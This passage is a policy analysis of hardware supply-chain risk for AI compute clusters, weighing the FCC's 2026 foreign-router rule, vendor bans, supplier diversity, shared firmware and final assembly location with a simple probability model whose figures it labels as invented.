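Experts drew different lessons from these cases when the FCC listed foreign-made routers in March 2026. The Internet Governance Project's *Fake Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that a router's age, and whether its maker still fixes flaws, matter much more than its origin. It found no factory backdoors in two other Chinese campaigns, Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon. The hackers used unpatched flaws, default passwords and management pages that owners left open to the internet. Volt Typhoon concentrated on old Cisco and Netgear routers that no longer received fixes, so a ban on new models could increase the risk by encouraging people to keep old ones.

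That last argument applies less to a frontier cluster, because AI companies replace their hardware quickly and have the money to do it. Another of the project's arguments, that more than 90% of the compromises involved processor designs from the United States, is weak because a processor's basic design has little to do with who wrote the careless software running on it.

A former US intelligence leader countered in CyberScoop's *Critics call FCC router rule a ‘big swing’* (2026) that origin matters more when the country is China, because Chinese law makes companies report flaws to the government first. The official added that a state can more easily interfere with supply chains in neighboring countries, which is a reason to worry about Taiwanese and Vietnamese factories too.

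Matt Wyckhouse, who founded the firmware security company Finite State, says in ClearanceJobs' *Foreign Made Routers Under Fire* (2026) that the country of manufacture doesn't necessarily determine whether a device is secure. He and the former official disagree less than it seems, because Wyckhouse was talking about the factory's location, while the official was mainly worried about a government's power over the company. A restriction on particular vendors fits both views better than one on all foreign production. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) also prefers the targeted process that the FCC once used against Huawei and ZTE, though largely because it thinks that process would survive a court challenge.

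### A model with invented figures

Much of this argument is about how likely each route is, and a little arithmetic shows why that matters so much. Suppose an attacker has several independent routes into a cluster, and route *i* has a probability pᵢ of succeeding at some point in the cluster's life. The chance that at least one succeeds is

R = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

Each term in brackets is the chance that one route fails, and Π means multiplying the terms for all the routes. A restriction changes pᵢ to pᵢ(1 − eᵢ), where eᵢ is the share of that route's risk that the restriction removes. Because eᵢ takes into account the risk of the replacement product, it is negative if the replacement is riskier.

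The figures below are invented, because the experts RAND interviewed disagreed so widely about supply chain attacks that a precise-looking estimate would be misleading. In the example, a vendor ban removes 80% of the risk from vendors acting under orders, and adding a location restriction halves the risk from factory insiders.

| Route (invented probabilities) | No restriction | Vendor ban | Vendor ban and location restriction |
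|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor acting under orders | 2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Insider at a factory or supplier | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Interception in transit | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Updates or remote maintenance | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ordinary flaw | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Any tampering (all but ordinary flaws)** | **5.4%** | **3.9%** | **3.4%** |
| **Any compromise** | **14.9%** | **13.5%** | **13.0%** |

Without restrictions, for example, the chance of tampering is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.98), or 5.4%. The vendor ban cuts this by more than a quarter, and the two restrictions together cut it by more than a third, which would be a good result for a rule that requires no laboratory.

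When ordinary flaws are counted, the same restrictions reduce the chance of any compromise by only about a tenth, because they don't address those flaws, which are the most likely cause. Halving the risk from ordinary flaws, without any restrictions, would lower the total to 10.1%. A company worried about its model weights should care about this total, since it loses the same weights whether the thief used a backdoor or an ordinary flaw.

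### When the answer changes

Different assumptions can make the vendor ban look excellent, useless or harmful. Each row below changes one assumption in the example and leaves out the location restriction.

| Assumption changed | Tampering, before and after the ban | Any compromise, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4%, then 3.9% | 14.9%, then 13.5% |
| A vendor acting under orders is a 10% risk, not 2% | 13.1%, then 5.4% | 21.8%, then 14.9% |
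| The ban removes only 10% of the vendor risk | 5.4%, then 5.2% | 14.9%, then 14.7% |
| The replacement's flaws are a 12% risk, not 10% | 5.4%, then 3.9% | 14.9%, then 15.4% |
| Attackers switch to updates, raising that risk to 4% | 5.4%, then 5.8% | 14.9%, then 15.2% |

A ban removes most of the tampering risk if the main danger is a vendor acting under orders, as Gilding believed in Huawei's case. A large American cloud company already avoids Huawei, so a ban on Huawei would remove closer to a tenth of its vendor risk. A new rule against a vendor it does use, such as Innolight, would have a larger effect.

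The replacement's flaws don't have to be much worse to cancel the benefit. With these figures, the ban raises the overall risk if the replacement's chance of being compromised through an ordinary flaw is above about 11.4%. Britain's inspections of Huawei can't show whether its competitors exceed that threshold.

A weakness of the model is that it treats the routes as independent, when attackers can switch between them. An intelligence service that can't give orders to a vendor will look for another way in. In the example, the ban stops reducing the risk of tampering if switching raises the risk from updates above about 3.6%. But breaking into an American company's update system takes time and people, and the company may catch the intruders, whereas a vendor acting under orders would help hide the change.

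The model also treats every successful attack as equally harmful. Halving the risk from ordinary flaws removes five percentage points of risk, while the vendor ban removes 1.6. The ban would still be the better choice if the average act of tampering did more than about three times the damage of the average break-in through a flaw. That could easily be true of sabotage, because a vendor might disable thousands of machines at once and leave the owner without replacements. It is less obvious for theft, since the hackers who find a flaw may be working for the same state.

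### One supplier or four

A restriction can also change how many suppliers a buyer has. Suppose a buyer divides its servers equally among four suppliers, and an attacker has an independent 2% chance of compromising each one (another invented figure). The chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. The expected share of affected servers is still 2%, the same as with one supplier, because each compromise affects only a quarter of them.

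For theft, the 7.8% matters more. Large training runs usually keep several copies of the model on different groups of servers, so a thief may need access to only some of the machines. Every additional supplier gives the thief another chance and the buyer more firmware to check.

To limit disruption, avoiding the loss of every server matters more than avoiding the compromise of any one supplier. The chance that an attacker can disable every server is 2% if the buyer has one supplier and about one in six million if it has four independent suppliers. Having four suppliers makes interruptions more likely, since compromising any one of them could interrupt a training run, but the operator could restart on the remaining three-quarters of the machines.

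During Britain's debate over 5G, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2021), a group of parliamentarians who oversee the country's spy agencies, argued in a 2019 statement that limiting the market to Ericsson and Nokia would lower security. It said that including a third supplier, even a less trusted one, would reduce dependence on the other two and maintain competition. After ministers excluded Huawei, the National Cyber Security Centre also warned that having only two suppliers reduced resilience and security, according to SCL's *UK’s reliance on two vendors poses risks to 5G network resilience*.

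The committee's argument is good for a phone network, which above all has to keep working, but weaker for a cluster that holds a secret. Suppose two trusted suppliers each carry a 2% risk and a third carries 6%. Adding the third cuts the chance of losing all the equipment at once from 0.04% to 0.0024%, but raises the chance that a spy gets in through at least one supplier from 4.0% to 9.7%.

It makes sense for an AI company to buy transceivers from several makers, because on encrypted links the main worry is that they all stop working. Management controllers could help a thief, so for those the company may do better with one design that its engineers know thoroughly.

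### Shared firmware

A successful attack on one supplier often helps with the next, as with the flaw in AMI's management controller firmware, but these figures assume that it doesn't. Suppose the firmware that all four suppliers share carries a 1.5% risk, and each supplier adds a separate 0.5%. Each supplier's total risk is still about 2%, but the results for the buyer are very different.

| Invented example | One supplier | Four independent suppliers | Four suppliers with shared firmware |
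|---|---|---|---|
| At least one compromised | 2% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Every machine affected | 2% | About 1 in 6 million | 1.5% |
| Expected share of machines affected | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If four suppliers use the same firmware, the buyer loses most of the protection against disruption that it wanted from having four, and is still more exposed to theft than it would be with one. The buyer might discover this from a list of the firmware inside each product, but not from counting the brands on an invoice.

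Salt Typhoon hackers tried to exploit more than 1,000 Cisco devices in about two months, according to Recorded Future's *RedMike (Salt Typhoon) Exploits Vulnerable Cisco Devices of Global Telecommunications Providers* (2025). Because the devices shared software, once the hackers had a method that worked on one unpatched device, attacking the next took very little extra effort.

Suppliers can also be compromised together because the same attackers target them all. Schneier's *More Attacks against Computer Automatic Update Systems* reported that the operation against ASUS had targeted six other companies. Kaspersky found that three of the victims, in three Asian countries, had signed their programs with unrelated certificates, so having separate signing keys didn't make their risks independent.

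### Final assembly in Mexico or Texas

Moving final assembly out of Asia while the boards still come from there affects only part of the insider risk. Suppose the invented 1% insider risk is split evenly between the board factory and the final assembly plant, and that better vetting and inspection at a Texas plant halves that plant's share. The insider risk then falls to 0.75%, and the total risk of tampering falls from 5.4% to 5.2%.

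This may slightly understate the benefit of assembling servers in Texas. Workers at the final assembly plant may load the firmware, so that plant might account for more than half the insider risk. The former official who spoke to CyberScoop would presumably also expect Chinese agents to find it harder to work in Texas than in a country near China. A plant close to the customer can also test the machines after their parts have crossed the Pacific, so it might detect a board that someone altered on the way.

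Mexico offers less of this. It is as far from China as Texas is, but American officials have no automatic right to inspect a factory there, and finished racks still have to cross the border by truck. If the extra journey raised the risk of interception from 0.5% to 0.75%, that increase would cancel the whole benefit in the Texas example. A company could reduce the risk with sealed trucks and a second check on arrival, which would cost much less than moving a factory.

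New assembly plants don't create independent suppliers either. If plants in Juárez and Houston both receive boards from one factory in Taiwan, an attacker there can compromise servers from both. The second plant does help if someone sabotages the first or a border dispute stops the trucks. But neither plant can run for long without boards, so a war over Taiwan would stop both.

Neither move affects the engineers who write the firmware. According to Morrison Foerster, a company that wants an FCC exemption for a foreign-made router must say where its firmware comes from, who is responsible for updates, and which parts only one supplier can provide. Officials would learn more about an AI server's risk of tampering from that information than from the address of its final assembly plant, but makers of AI servers don't have to provide it.
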